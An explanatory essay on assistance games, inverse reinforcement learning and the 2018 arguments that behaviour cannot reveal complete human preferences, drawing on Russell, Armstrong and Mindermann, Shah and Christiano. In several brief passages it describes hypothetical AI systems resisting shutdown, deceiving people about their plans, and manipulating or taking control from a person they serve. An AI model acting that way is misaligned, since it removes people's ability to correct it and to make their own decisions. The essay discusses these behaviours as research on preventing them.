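# Assistance games after 2018: the continued defense of inferring complete human preferences

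## What is an assistance game, and what would it mean to learn all of a person's preferences?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a range of guesses about what the person wants and narrows them by observing the person's actions. It is scored only on how well things turn out for that person. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in 2016 as an alternative to the usual way of building AI systems, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it as written. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist in the group, made the idea central to his 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI.

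The usual method goes wrong when the designer writes down the wrong objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which defined the game, gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. If a machine learned people's goals from their behavior, nobody would have to write the objective down correctly. But in 2018 several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, argued that behavior cannot reveal a person's complete preferences, however much of it a machine observes, and that research should have a less ambitious goal. The Berkeley group continued to hold that machines should serve a person's complete preferences.

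### Rewards, policies and planners

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, explains the basic ideas with a robot named Robbie who watches a person named Harriet book flights. Her *reward function* gives every situation or action a number for how good it is for her. For example, she might value an aisle seat 3.6 units above a window seat and lose 1.4 units to the bother of opening the seat map to change seats. Her *policy* specifies what she does in every situation, such as when the airline assigns her a window seat, when the aisle costs extra, or when she is late for a meeting. Robbie sees samples of her policy but never sees her reward function.

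Something in Harriet's head turns her reward function into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the *planner* and define it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. All of a person's reasoning, haste and bias belongs to the planner, so their formalism represents a person as a pair of a planner and a reward function. Two travelers with the same reward function can still act differently because one always checks the seat map and the other never thinks of it.

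To learn anything from Harriet's choices, Robbie needs an assumption about her planner. Early work assumed that people choose perfectly. A common, less strict assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational* (or "noisily rational"), meaning that they choose better options more often and make fewer random errors as the stakes grow. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × value), where value is the reward that the action leads to and λ measures how reliably the person chooses. With two options whose values differ by d, the person takes the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λd)). At λ = 0 both options are equally likely, and as λ grows toward infinity the choice becomes perfect. At λ = 1 a person picks the better option 52% of the time when d is 0.1 and 95% of the time when d is 3.

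*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. Its Bayesian form begins with a *prior*, the probabilities that the machine assigns to the possible reward functions before it sees any evidence. Suppose Robbie considers only two possibilities, the Harriet just described and a Harriet who does not care where she sits, and gives each a probability of one half. With λ = 1, the Harriet who likes the aisle gains 2.2 units by opening the seat map and does so 90% of the time. The indifferent Harriet would lose 1.4 units and opens it 20% of the time. The airline then assigns Harriet a window seat, and she accepts it without looking at the map. The Harriet who likes the aisle would do this 10% of the time and the indifferent Harriet 80% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives a new probability, the *posterior*, of 11% that she likes the aisle. If she does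 the same on her next flight, it falls to about 1.5%. These numbers depend on the assumed planner, because a Harriet who loved aisle seats but never thought to look would also accept the window seat.

Russell came to IRL in 1997, when he and two colleagues who studied animal movement wanted to train a simulated insect by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They did not know what reward a fly or a cockroach was collecting. Economists had worked on a closely related problem, which they called structural estimation, since the late 1970s. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the 2016 paper, described IRL as a way to model behavior with one built-in assumption, that the person is pursuing a goal.

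### The formal definition

IRL alone does not make a helpful machine. A robot that watched Harriet make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function would get coffee for itself. The designer can easily fix this by tying the reward to Harriet, so that the robot makes her coffee while she washes her face. A harder problem is that standard IRL assumes Harriet acts as if she were alone. Russell gives the example of a surgeon teaching a robot. She explains what she is doing, points out an incision that would be too deep and describes what to do if something goes wrong. None of this makes sense if she is simply performing an operation, so an algorithm that assumes she is will misread her.

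Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put both parties into one model. Their game has these parts:

- a set of world states, *S*;
- a set of actions for the human, *A*ᴴ, and another for the machine, *A*ᴿ;
- a transition rule, *T*, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, Θ, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), in which the parameter θ stands for the human's preferences;
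- a probability distribution *P*₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from *P*₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know *P*₀, which is the machine's prior. At each step, both players see the current state and each chooses an action. Both then receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), and see what the other did. The human's policy can depend on θ and the whole history of play, while the machine's can depend only on the history. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

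The human has an incentive to teach and the machine to learn because they share a payoff, and a machine with a better idea of θ earns more reward for the human. The definition includes no separate reward for teaching or learning. An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues also had a machine help a person with a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment, which leaves out her incentive to teach. The 2016 paper also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, in which the machine needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ.

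The paper called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Russell's book treats "assistance game" as a new name for the same thing, but Hadfield-Menell uses the term more broadly. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he called CIRL the simplest case of an assistance game and pointed out that the real situation involves many people, whose preferences change.

### The paperclip and staple game

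Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the definition with an office-supplies game that Russell retells in his book. Harriet values a paperclip at *t* dollars and a staple at 1 − *t* dollars. At *t* = 0.45, for example, ten paperclips and twenty staples are worth $15.50 to her. She knows *t*, but Robbie initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each player's payoff is the total value to Harriet of everything the two have made.

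Harriet's best choice depends on how Robbie will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses. Russell resolves this circularity by iterated best response. He fixes a policy for one player, finds the other player's best reply, then finds the best reply to that, and continues until neither policy changes.

If Harriet acts as an ordinary demonstrator, she makes whatever is worth most on her own turn. She makes two paperclips if *t* is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. Robbie's payoff is linear in *t*, so Robbie needs only the mean of its posterior. If Harriet makes two paperclips, *t* lies between 0.5 and 1 with a mean of 0.75, so 90 paperclips have an expected value of $67.50, compared with $50 for 50 of each. By the same reasoning, Robbie makes 90 staples if she makes two staples. If she makes one of each, *t* must be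 0.5, so Robbie makes 50 of each, which are worth $50, rather than 90 of either item, which would be worth $45.

Now let Harriet reply to this Robbie. Her total payoffs are as follows.

| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92*t* |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − *t*) |

One of each beats two paperclips when 51 > 92*t*, that is, when *t* is below 51/92, or about 0.554. It beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − *t*), that is, when *t* is above 41/92, or about 0.446. So Harriet should make one of each when *t* is between these values, which are the thresholds of 44.6 and 55.4 cents in the book. Robbie's replies do not change. If she makes one of each, his posterior now covers that whole range, but its mean is still 0.5. Her other two choices are even stronger evidence than before that she prefers one item.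 Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

In the band, Harriet is teaching Robbie. At *t* = 0.49 an ordinary demonstrator would make two staples, worth $1.02. Harriet makes one of each, worth $1.00, giving up two cents to inform Robbie better. Robbie then produces $50 worth of goods for her instead of $45.90. An algorithm that assumed she was an ordinary demonstrator would infer that *t* was exactly 0.5.

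The gain from teaching in this game is small on average. If Robbie ignored Harriet's move and made 50 of each item, the two would earn $51.50 in expectation. If Harriet acts as an ordinary demonstrator and Robbie learns from watching her, they earn $69.00, and her teaching raises this to $69.27. If Robbie knew *t* from the start, they would earn $69.28. Russell writes that Robbie never learns Harriet's preferences exactly but still acts just as it would if it did. This is true except in two narrow ranges just outside the band, together about a quarter of one percent of the possible values of *t*, where a fully informed Robbie would make 50 of each and this one makes 90 of a single item.

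Russell also calls the solution the only equilibrium, but there is at least one other. Harriet could signal a liking for staples by making two paperclips, with Robbie reading the signal in reverse. Neither would gain by dropping this code alone, though it pays slightly less, about $68.28. The players can do badly if they use different codes. When *t* is 0.9 and Harriet makes two paperclips in the ordinary sense, a Robbie that reads in reverse makes 90 staples, and she ends up with $10.80 instead of $82.80. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found the same weakness in a game where the person is still learning which option is best. Strategies that use her actions purely as a code can learn as well as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the machine decodes them wrongly. The equilibrium analysis leaves this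 problem out because it looks for the best that two players could do if they had agreed on their policies in advance. The 2016 paper concedes that nobody can program a human being to follow such an agreement.

The same paper tested teaching with a simulated robot on a grid where some places were worth more than others. In the first half of each run, the human steered while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random place and acted alone. The simulated human either acted as an expert, going straight to the most valuable spot and staying there, or took a route that showed the robot more of the map. The robot inferred the rewards with an IRL method that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features to learn, the instructive routes led to lower regret, which is the value the robot lost by not following the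 best policy.

Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ, the robot's assumption about how reliable the human was. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from her actions, and one that assumes she acts perfectly cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best route. Programs played both the human and the robot, so the results show that teaching helps but not that people do it well. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger games and found the same pattern, in which the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

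### Ambitious and narrow value learning

One number can describe a preference between paperclips and staples, but a person also has preferences about her health, her friends, her country and what happens after her death, and researchers disagree about how much of this a machine should try to learn. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two extremes in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the ambitious end, the AI learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. If she died tomorrow, it could carry on with her goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. It might act quite differently from her over months or years if it calculated that this served her better. At the narrow end, the AI learns the nearer goals she is pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without putting anyone out, or fixing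 a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes she would recognize as mistakes, but it does not look for a better life plan for her.

Christiano thought the ambitious version was very hard even with unlimited computing power. It needs answers where people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and he doubted that "what I want" has a single meaning in many of these cases. He also worried that narrow learning might not be enough, since a clever machine will eventually make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will want to use them. Still, he expected narrow learning to go further than it first appears. A person clearly wants to stay in effective control of her AI systems, and a machine could learn and pursue this goal without settling any question about the distant future. It could also help her deliberate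 with fewer errors, and leave the large questions for her to work out that way.

Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defined the ambitious version more precisely as learning an explicit utility function (here equivalent to a reward function) from human behavior and then maximizing it. The function must capture what humans care about well enough that an AI optimizing it with superhuman ability would make the world better for people than they could themselves. Shah contrasts this with most work on IRL, which aims to imitate a person and can at best match her. He asks whether such a function could be learned with unlimited computing power and data, where the learner can place a person in any simulated environment, give her false memories of how she got there, and record what she does. If a good utility function cannot be learned even then, solving the practical difficulties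 would not help.

A system that learns only what a person wants in one task can still outperform that person at it. Russell describes the work of Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng, who used IRL to teach model helicopters the loops and spirals of expert pilots. The algorithm inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly, but none of the pilot's other preferences. The helicopter then flew that path better than the pilot, who reacts more slowly and is always correcting small mistakes.

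The formal definition of an assistance game lets the machine learn a few of a person's preferences or all of them, because the designer can make Θ as small or as large as they like. If the unknown parameter is a single number between 0 and 1, the machine learns one narrow preference. Russell intends the large version. The first of his three principles for beneficial machines makes the realization of human preferences the machine's only objective, and he puts no limit on which preferences count. The shared reward in his assistance game is therefore the person's whole reward function.

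In Shah's definition, learning ends in an explicit function that the AI then optimizes. An assistance game has no such endpoint. After Harriet makes two paperclips, Robbie knows only that *t* is above 0.554, and acts on that. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, says that a machine of this kind will be uncertain about people's objectives but still obliged to pursue them. It can act well on a rough estimate of the reward function as long as Harriet's behavior moves its posterior toward the right one.

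## Why did critics in 2018 think complete preferences could not be inferred from behavior?

Critics in 2018 made several versions of the argument that behavior cannot reveal a person's complete preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann presented the most formal one at that year's NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in a paper that describes a person as a planner and a reward function. Rohin Shah gathered less formal versions in *Value Learning*, a series of posts by himself and others on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, a 2019 announcement for a Cambridge reading group, Garriga Alonso called learning all of human values the "traditional" agenda of AI safety research and described the series as a challenge to it.

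### Any reward function fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine is given the person's environment and her complete policy, information no real machine has. It can therefore predict what she will do in every situation, and watching her for longer would add no information. Its remaining task is to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are *compatible* with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that a person with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as she does.

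Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line and uses the planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. Knowing a person's whole policy therefore rules out no reward function. A machine can narrow the possibilities only by making an assumption about the planner that it cannot get from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can conclude how things ought to be from how they are without an extra premise.

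Suppose Harriet eats a slice of cake every evening. Here are four explanations, in all of which skipping the cake is worth 0 to her.

| Explanation | Value to her of eating the cake | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | +1 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Weak-willed dieter | −1 (2 for the taste, −3 for her health later) | Counts later consequences at half their weight |
| Creature of habit | 0 | Eats cake every evening, whatever the rewards are |
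| Perverse cake hater | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |

The dieter eats the cake because her planner scores it at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is above zero. All four explanations predict with certainty that the person will eat cake every night, but the right help differs. Robbie should have a cake ready for the cake lover and keep cake away from the dieter and the cake hater. What Robbie does makes no difference for the creature of habit.

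Suppose Robbie starts with probabilities of 40% for the cake lover, 40% for the dieter and 10% for each of the others. The four explanations predict Harriet's behavior equally well, so these probabilities stay the same even after a thousand evenings. The expected value of a slice is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so Robbie takes the cake away. If it had started with 50% for the cake lover and 30% for the dieter, the expected value would be +0.1 and Robbie would bring her cake, even though her behavior was the same.

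Robbie could ask Harriet what she wants, but her answer is also something she does, so her complete policy already includes it. Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) counts what people say as part of their behavior. If Harriet says she wishes she could stop eating cake, she might be a dieter who means it, a cake lover who wants to seem disciplined, or someone who says it every evening out of habit.

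Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could not always identify a single reward function. Some of the older ambiguities are harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which option is better. Others can be resolved by observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. More environments don't resolve the ambiguity critics raised in 2018, which is about how rational the person is and remains even if the machine can predict what she would do in every environment.

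Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a machine could do if it guessed the wrong reward function. They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a machine that receives a corrupted reward signal. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far its value falls short of the best policy's. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

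The bound holds because every reward function has a negative. A policy's regret under *R* is its distance from the highest achievable value of *V*, and its regret under −*R* is its distance from the lowest. The two distances add up to the whole range, so at least one is half the range or more. In the cake example, suppose Robbie knows only that a slice is worth either +1 or −1 to Harriet. If it always brings cake, or never does, she could lose 1 unit every evening. If it brings cake every other evening, she loses an average of half a unit per evening either way, and no other policy has a better worst case. The bound applies only to the worst case, and a machine with a good prior could do much better on average.

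### Simplicity does not single out the right explanation

Theorems like this one, which show that no method works without assumptions, usually lose their force once the learner prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the perverse cake hater, even though she seems contrived.

They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher probability. Three of the four explanations of Harriet's cake are what they call degenerate pairs. Anyone who has a person's policy π can construct them without knowing anything else about her:

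- The creature of habit pairs a planner that always returns π with a reward function that is 0 everywhere.
- The cake lover pairs a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.
- The cake hater pairs an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the cake lover's reward function.

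A short program can turn any compatible pair, including the one that truly describes Harriet, into her policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, because the extra parts, such as a search for the highest number, take only a few lines of code. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation of Harriet's behavior.

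How small "slightly" is depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair takes pages. The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations in short programs. Defining "reasonable" in general is an old, unsolved problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann then show that any pair of a planner and a reward function has a negative of about the same complexity. The negative pair puts a minus sign in front of both. The negative planner flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what the original planner would do, so the two signs cancel and the behavior stays the same. The negative of the dieter dislikes the taste of cake (−2) and welcomes what it does to her body (+3). Her planner flips these numbers, counts the later one at half weight, and eats the cake. Robbie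 should hide the cake from the dieter and bake one for her negative. But the two behave identically, and one description is only two minus signs longer than the other.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. One could penalize slow programs, but the creature of habit needs hardly more computing time than the policy does. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each degenerate pair already has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that someone could then build others that split the complexity in whatever proportion was required. In machine learning, the usual counterpart of a simplicity prior is regularization, which penalizes a model for being complicated. In his introduction to Armstrong's post in the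 series, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Shah noted that the proof does not clearly carry over to every kind of regularization, though he thought it suggested that regularization would not be enough.

In the last step of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair, which matches human judgments about what Harriet wants and where she goes wrong, is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. They support this with three informal arguments. If they are right, a simplicity prior would favor the degenerate pairs.

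The critics first argue that a sensible pair, meaning an account of a person's preferences and of how the person acts on them, must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each such bias is in each situation. They also argue that a sensible pair contains information about whoever judges it sensible. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, people within one culture disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behavior without finding one. The economic theory of revealed preference offers a rule, but it assumes that people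 choose rationally, and someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

### An objection from physics

This last step is the weakest, because the same reasoning seems to show that Occam's razor fails in physics. We can describe the history of the universe as laws applied to initial conditions, just as we can describe a policy as a planner applied to a reward function. Physics has degenerate pairs too. The initial conditions could be empty, with one law that lists everything that will ever happen, or they could be the whole list, with laws that do nothing. Neither pair is much more complex than the simplest description of the same events. The real laws and initial conditions are complicated, they contain information that a list of events does not (such as what would have happened if things had started differently), and physicists have not finished finding them after centuries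 of work. If these facts do not make Occam's razor useless in physics, the corresponding facts about planners and reward functions do not make it useless for finding preferences.

The three informal arguments show only that the sensible pair is complex, but they need to show that it is more complex than the simplest pair. The shortest program that produces Harriet's policy may work by running her real planner on her real reward function. If so, the degenerate pairs, which contain her policy, would also contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it.

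The best answer uses the paper's point that a sensible pair determines both Harriet's policy and how bad each of her mistakes is. The mistakes are trivial to specify in a degenerate pair, because the cake lover and the creature of habit never make any and the cake hater always makes the worst one available. The program for the sensible pair has to produce a detailed record of mistakes as well as the policy. It can be about as short as the program for the policy alone only if some short program can work out the mistakes from the policy, and nobody has found one. This is not a proof, and the conjecture is still open, because anyone who believes that the sensible pair is the simplest source of the policy should expect such a program to exist.

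The rest of the argument does not depend on the conjecture. Every reward function still fits every policy when paired with a suitable planner, and the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest explanation. The negated pair is a problem even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, because the two differ in complexity by only a few bits, and the order could reverse in a language whose basic planner minimizes instead of maximizing. Two minus signs that cancel are harmless in physics, where both versions of a theory predict the same events and nobody needs anything more from them, but a machine that serves Harriet has to act on the sign of her reward function.

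### What assumptions might rescue the project

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that their result was "no reason for despair," because there is a lot of room between assuming that people choose noisily but rationally, which is too strong, and assuming only that simple explanations are better, which is too weak. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann called these *normative assumptions*, because they are about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hoped that a small set of these assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

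In the critics' example, Alice is playing poker and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence. Her two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other here, yet her call fits both. If we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this assumes that we could tell which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nothing in the brain labels them.

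Armstrong's post in the series describes a machine whose preferences are unclear even though everyone can read its program. It starts by pressing the first of two buttons and changes buttons each time a person outside uses a switch. One could say that it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, as forced brain surgery might. One could equally say that it wants to press the second button and the switch frees it from some obligation, or that the switch changes which button it enjoys.

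In the discussion under the post, a reader argued that a few obvious constraints would solve the problem. The reader's example was that someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, instead of stabbing themselves, gives evidence against the idea that people do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong agreed that it is easy to rule out any particular bad explanation, and that saying people are neither always rational nor always anti-rational rules out several at once. But he thought many bad explanations would remain that were simpler than the right one, and that anyone who kept adding constraints until only the right one was left would in effect have written it out by hand. He also said he wanted to make IRL work rather than abandon it, and then spent several years looking for suitable assumptions.

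Shah found it puzzling that people infer each other's goals as well as they do, and suggested that they may be born with a prior that makes this possible. Another commenter proposed that people understand others by simulating them with their own, similar brains, and noted that they are worse at understanding people whose brains work unusually. If either is right, humans do use assumptions that let them infer goals, but nobody has written these down in a form a machine could use.

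### Separating mistakes from preferences

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without theorems, in an essay that Shah reprinted in the series. He asked readers to imagine having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and then trying to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical difficulty. He thought it was still wide open, and that it would be very hard even if the person made only simple decisions in a toy universe.

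Ordinary machine learning rewards accurate prediction, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces what that person does. To do better than the person, the machine needs a second model that separates their mistakes from the behavior it should keep. Christiano called this error model "the main affair" and doubted that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behavior. Training for accurate prediction cannot produce the error model, because many ways of dividing behavior into mistakes and preferences give the same predictions.

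He also doubted that the division always has a correct answer. Human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution, and the most principled answer to what the brain is optimizing is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's values. He thought progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but would more likely show that the question "wasn't well defined."

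Christiano still considered learning goals from behavior a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers could start building useful systems right away. In a narrow domain, people behave roughly rationally, and a simple model of their errors is about right. That could be enough for driving from one place to another, but he did not expect it to be enough for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where decisions have consequences far beyond one domain.

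*Future directions for ambitious value learning* argues that people are too complicated for any model of their mistakes to be correct, including the best one available. A machine that relies on such a model has a *misspecified* model, meaning that the true planner is not among the possibilities it considers. The machine may then learn the wrong preferences with high confidence.

Suppose Harriet has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort on any day, and having it done is worth either 2 units to her or nothing. Robbie considers these equally likely and assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with λ = 5. She puts the paper off for six days. Under Robbie's model, if she cared about the paper, she would see almost no difference between writing it today and writing it tomorrow, so each day she would be about equally likely to write or wait. Six delays in a row would then have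 a probability of about 1.6%, compared with about 95% if she did not care. Robbie's probability that she cares therefore falls from 50% to 1.6%. When she writes the paper on the last day, it rises only to 37%, because someone who did not care could also have written it through a single random slip.

Now suppose that Harriet does care, but her planner discounts everything after today to 60% of its value. Writing the paper today costs 1 and brings a later benefit of 2, which feels like 1.2, so the gain feels like 0.2. Writing it tomorrow would bring a net benefit of 1, which feels like 0.6 today. She therefore puts it off every day until the ninth, when she can no longer delay and 0.2 is better than nothing. Robbie saw exactly this behavior, but got the wrong answer because it allowed only for random mistakes, and hers were systematic. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, Owain Evans and colleagues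 had already shown in 2015 that repeated mistakes can mislead a learner that assumes noisy rationality.

Checking the model's predictions may not reveal the error. If Harriet practices scales for 99 days and gives a concert on the 100th, a model in which she enjoys scales predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model in which she is practicing for the concert, but which is wrong about two of the days, scores lower. Offering her a faster way to prepare would make the difference obvious, since the first model predicts that she would keep playing scales. But even this kind of test would not reveal some errors. If Harriet the dieter turned down a free cure for her cravings because she expected to relapse anyway, a model in which she simply loves cake would have predicted that too.

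A machine that believes Harriet makes mistakes also has a reason to make decisions for her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a person's policy includes what she does when someone manipulates or coerces her. They say a machine overrides her preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behavior serves them badly, as a manipulative advertisement does on a small scale. In their model, a machine that is slightly unsure what she wants can gain expected reward by changing her into someone whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, as long as this does little damage under the reward function it considers more likely. If she is not fully rational, it can gain by replacing her choices with better ones even when it is certain of her reward function. They conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They say the model's main problem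 is that it cannot represent her interest in making her own decisions.

### Shah's conclusion

In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah wrote that the approach was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for." He thought AI systems would have to outperform people, because economic incentives would otherwise push developers toward unsafe methods that did. A machine that learned values from behavior could outperform people only by correcting for their mistakes, and every way of correcting for them required an assumption that might be wrong. One proposal was that the machine should ask people how they want to live while they work out their values, then learn their values only from the lives they would prefer. Shah replied that this also contains a model of mistakes, in which people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. He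 considered it better than most such models, though the person who proposed it admitted he was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted his own life to go.

The same discussion raised the possibility that a person has no definite preferences to learn. The false memories in Shah's thought experiment might turn someone into a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is today and treating her existing memories as part of her. If that was not acceptable, he wrote, any approach in which an AI optimizes an expected utility function would fail, including value learning.

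*Future directions for ambitious value learning* makes one criticism that applies directly to assistance games. Once a machine that is uncertain about a person's reward function has seen all the evidence, it will maximize the average of the reward functions that remain. That average is a single function, and it may be wrong if the machine's assumptions about her planner were wrong. Shah added that most researchers did not regard uncertainty as a solution to this problem and that it was useful for other reasons. The criticism does not address how the machine behaves while it is still learning. In the comments, Shah even named CIRL as work that was moving away from machines that maximize an explicit utility function, because in that game the human and the robot optimize the reward together and the robot does not have to represent it.

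Shah still thought ambitious value learning was worth pursuing, because a method that could not find a person's true utility function might find one that was good enough. The rest of the series covers whether an advanced AI needs a utility function at all, and then narrow value learning.

The objections from 2018 are:

1. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, so behavior alone cannot identify a person's preferences, even if a machine observes all of it.
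2. A preference for simple explanations does not solve this, because degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible and the negative of the right explanation is about as simple as the right one.
3. A machine that is to do better than a person must know which of her actions are mistakes, and accurate prediction of her behavior does not provide this.
4. Any explicit model of human mistakes will be wrong somewhere, and a machine that uses it can become confident in the wrong preferences.
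5. Uncertainty about the reward function does not remove the problem, because a machine that has seen all the evidence still ends up maximizing one function.
6. People may not have a definite, complete set of preferences for a machine to find.

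## How did Human Compatible defend complete preferences as the target?

Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, the year after the critics made their case, and kept complete preferences as the target. He wants machines that serve everything a person cares about, as far into the future as she cares about it, and that start out not knowing what that is. He defines preferences as separate from everyday choices and expects psychology and neuroscience to help machines infer the preferences from the choices.

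### The three principles

Most AI research follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine optimizes it. This worked while machines were weak, because anyone who had chosen a bad objective could usually switch the machine off and try again. A much more capable machine would resist attempts to switch it off, and might deceive people about its plans until it had achieved its objective. People would then have to get the objective right the first time, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people want. Russell's alternative is a set of three principles, which he gives on page 173 as a guide for researchers and not as laws for a machine to obey:

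1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

One of Russell's examples, on page 180, suggests why the preferences should be complete. A domestic robot looking after hungry children finds the refrigerator empty. It knows how nutritious the family cat is but not how much the family loves it. Making dinner is a narrow task, but doing it safely depends on a preference unrelated to food, which a designer listing the relevant preferences in advance could easily have left out. Russell himself uses the story to argue that companies have a commercial reason to build machines that ask first, because a single robot cooking a family's cat would put the whole domestic-robot industry out of business.

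Russell's first principle makes human preferences the robot's only objective because any other goal would compete with them. A robot that valued its own survival would have a reason to act against people whenever the two conflicted. Russell's robot may still protect itself, but only because it can't help anyone if it is broken, or because its owner would be unhappy about paying for repairs. The principle covers only human preferences because these already include concern for animals, and Russell finds it hard to justify building machines that care more about animals than people do. He adds in a note that Antarctic krill outnumber humans by about fifty thousand to one, so a machine that gave every animal equal weight would be a catastrophe for people.

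Russell writes "preferences" instead of "values" to keep moral theory out of the discussion. In economics and AI, a value is a measure of how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise," and he wants machines to learn this for each person separately. A robot in a vegetarian household should predict that the family doesn't want meat, but it doesn't become a vegetarian itself, so it can still cook steak for neighbors who borrow it for a party. Russell does not think one model for each person on Earth is excessive, since Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. The models would also have a lot in common. A robot in the home of a Green Party member in Berkeley could immediately guess that the owner probably recycles, and correct the guess if it sees a monster truck in the driveway.

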